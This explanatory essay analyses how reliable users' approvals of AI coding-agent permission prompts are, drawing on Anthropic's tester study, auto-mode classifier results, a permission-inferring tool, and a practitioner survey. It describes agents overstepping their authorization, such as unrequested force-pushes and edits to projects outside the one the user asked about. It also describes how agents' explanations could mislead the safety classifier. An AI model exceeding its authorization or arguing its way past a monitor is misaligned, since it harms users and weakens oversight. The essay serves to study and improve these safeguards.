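To find out how often people approve something they shouldn't, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

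The earlier calculations treated every approval as correct. If people approve 86.4% of the acts they ought to refuse, an approval is much weaker evidence. Suppose that people approve every permitted act. An approval then multiplies the odds that the act is permitted by

P(approved | permitted) / P(approved | not permitted) = 1 / 0.864 = 1.16

If a set of acts is either all permitted or all forbidden, and the approvals are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the acts are permitted by about 1.16, and ten approvals multiply them by about 4.3. An agent that began at even odds would be 54% confident that the acts are permitted after one approval and 81% confident after ten.

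The testers became less careful as they answered more prompts, so the time of an approval matters too.

| Point in the session | Dangerous commands stopped | Factor for one approval | Factor for ten independent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | About 17% | 1.20 | 6.4 |
| All sessions together | 13.6% | 1.16 | 4.3 |
| After 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 1.05 | 1.7 |

If the purchasing assistant's principal approved unwanted purchases as readily, the four approvals would raise the probability of a limit of at least 100 dollars from 90% to only 91.5%, instead of 94.7%, under the uniform prior and weak sampling. The assistant also couldn't rely on the smallest set of purchases that fits the record, because one mistaken approval would put an unwanted purchase in that set.

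The factor of 4.3 is optimistic because it assumes that approvals are independent, and approvals given by habit are not. Suppose that 86.4% of people approve everything without reading it, and the other 13.6% catch every dangerous command. The first group would approve a forbidden command every time, so ten approvals from one person would multiply the odds by the same 1.16 as a single approval. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study doesn't show how close real users come to this extreme. If the average rate applies, the factor for ten approvals by one person could be anywhere from 1.16 to 4.3.

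A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval, so a record that drops refusals loses the more informative answers. If people refuse 3% of the acts they would permit on reflection, perhaps because they misread a prompt, one refusal multiplies the odds against permission by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. Ten independent approvals then multiply the odds in favour by only about 3.2.

If users stopped unwelcome commands as rarely as the testers did, and never refused a welcome one, a 97% approval rate would mean that 22% of prompts were for unwelcome commands. The true share is probably far lower, since people also refuse a command when they merely want the step done differently, but the approval rate doesn't rule out 22%.

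Paid testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may catch more. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and it is harder to notice an agent slightly exceeding its instructions. Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Flagged sessions are unusual, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode.

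### When the reviewer mistakes one approval for a pattern

Auto mode allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A classifier, a language model with a set of decision rules, checks most other actions. Under its consent rule, the user's request establishes what is authorized, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches, which are parallel versions of the code. For the purchasing assistant, "get the office ready for Monday" would not authorize a new printer.

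Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but treated weak evidence of consent as enough. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes. The agent then tried a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned and which can overwrite a project's shared history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern".

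In the second kind of miss, the classifier treated approval of one act as covering a similar act, without accounting for how much damage the new act could do. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

A more cautious classifier would have missed fewer overeager actions but blocked more ordinary ones. The classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick check that errs towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Adding the second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

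The 52 cases have a selection problem too, because an action entered the test set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. If Anthropic's employees are anything like the paid testers, many overeager actions went unnoticed. Those would tend to be less conspicuous, and the 17% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles them.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. It removes the explanations because an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, and the classifier might accept that. When Anthropic put the explanations and tool output back, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. A version given only the actions missed the fewest of these cases, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't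 see their requests.

A similar confusion can arise when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so a task that the first agent invented looks as if the user authorized it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still recognizable as that agent's choice.

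### A tool that builds permissions from past calls

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a command to Claude Code, now called /fewer-permission-prompts, that infers permissions from the agent's own record. According to Anthropic's list of commands, it scans the user's transcripts for common read-only calls and adds a list of allowed calls to the project's settings. The calls are either shell commands or requests to outside tools through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

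Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, tested the tool in May and described its steps in more detail:

1. It reads up to 50 of the most recent sessions, from all of the user's projects.
2. It counts the calls of each kind.
3. It keeps read-only calls, and drops those that Claude Code already allows or that could run arbitrary code.
4. It presents up to 20 kinds of call that occurred at least three times, with the most frequent first.
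5. It adds them to the settings file of the current project.

In Masaoka's case, 565 shell commands and 52 MCP calls produced only four rules, all for tools that search or read documentation. Commands for searching and listing files were frequent, but Claude Code already allowed them. The tool left out commands that create folders, delete files, or run Python programs.

The read-only filter avoids the most serious selection problem, which is that a tool relying on frequency alone could turn a long run of careless approvals into permission to delete files. The filter determines eligibility by what a call does, so the approval record affects only which eligible calls get a rule. A wrong inference also does less harm than it would for a deletion, because reading doesn't change the files.

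The other problems remain. Three calls in 50 sessions show that the agent often proposes an action, not that the user approves of it. The official description mentions calls, not the user's answers, so a call that ran while prompts were off, or even one the user refused, may count as much as an approval. A useful tool that the agent has called only twice gets no rule, so the user must keep answering needless questions about it.

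The rules can also allow more than the calls that produced them. Masaoka's four rules name whole tools, so they allow any query, not just those in the transcripts. That is harmless for public documentation. But if the tool read email, three requests for a delivery notice could lead to a rule that covers the whole mailbox. The agent could then read private messages the user never meant to share, even without changing anything in the mailbox.

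Counting calls across projects can also mislead, because the calls may have been acceptable only because the user ran them somewhere safe. The resulting rule goes into the current project's settings, which teams often share, so a colleague may work under permissions inferred from someone else's record. The user can check the proposed list first, which helps if they read it more carefully than an ordinary prompt.

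According to Anthropic, Claude Code's setup check, /doctor, offers to pre-approve read-only commands that the user frequently denies. Taken literally, this makes repeated refusals a reason to grant permission. People might deny a harmless command simply to end an interruption, and pre-approval would suit them. But someone who denied it to keep a file private would want a rule that blocks it. The check asks for confirmation before it changes anything, so the user can correct a wrong guess.

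### Rules that users write to stop the prompts

Many users' own rules are much broader than the tool's. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can delete files or send data. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule had a broad one in the first case, and about half did in the second.

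A rule that allows all Python commands can begin with one reasonable approval. The agent asks to run a Python test, the user approves, and the next prompt differs only in the test's name. To stop the prompts, the user allows every command that starts with "python". That rule also covers programs the agent hasn't written yet, so the user has extended permission from a few acts to nearly all possible acts because the commands share a first word.

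Writing narrow rules takes persistence. In *Stop asking me* (2026), the developer built templates with more than 80 patterns and spent a week adjusting them. The agent kept combining commands in ways that still triggered permission prompts, so the developer replaced the patterns with one broad allowance. That rule reflects the developer's wish to stop being interrupted more than a judgment about each command it covers.

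According to Anthropic, the prompt's option to stop further questions is permanent for a shell command in one project folder, but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. In the June figures, 62% of users had either chosen this option for a shell command, which covers only that command, or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, which covers nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and these sessions add actions to the transcripts without any answers from the user.

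Auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic's reason is that a broad rule would keep the classifier from seeing the commands that can do the most damage. In effect, auto mode doesn't treat a user's rule allowing any Python program as a considered decision about each program. The suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

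### What practitioners say about their approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of them said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close.

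These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and carelessness is probably more common than they suggest. When asked about their attention in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but the paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. The two groups and their settings differed, but the contrast is a reason not to take reported care at face value.

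Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and should not by itself count as a wish for the same decision in future. This counts directly against systems that predict permission from past answers. Those answers are still useful, because people check some requests more carefully than others. Of those surveyed, 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Approval of an unusual deletion may therefore be stronger evidence of what the user wants than approval of the twentieth test run. An agent could allow for this if it recorded how unusual each request was and how many prompts had come before it.

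The survey also gives some support to the read-only filter. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 61.7% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, which it can obtain just by reading, so read-only actions and permitted actions overlap a great deal but not completely.

Approvals also depend on circumstances that the record may leave out. Most respondents (82.2%) were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes can't spread, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Approval in a disposable test environment is therefore weak evidence that the user would approve the same command on a company's live database, but a record that lists only commands and answers would not distinguish the two.

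Even a careful approval may cover less than the agent assumes. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. It treated access to the workspace as permission to change the other projects in it.

Refusals are ambiguous too. A person who declines a request to open a password file may object to that one command, or to any approach that needs the password. If the record contains only "refused", an agent can't tell whether another way of getting the password is also forbidden. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean. An agent would then learn from one broad refusal that a group of acts is forbidden, including some it had never thought to propose.
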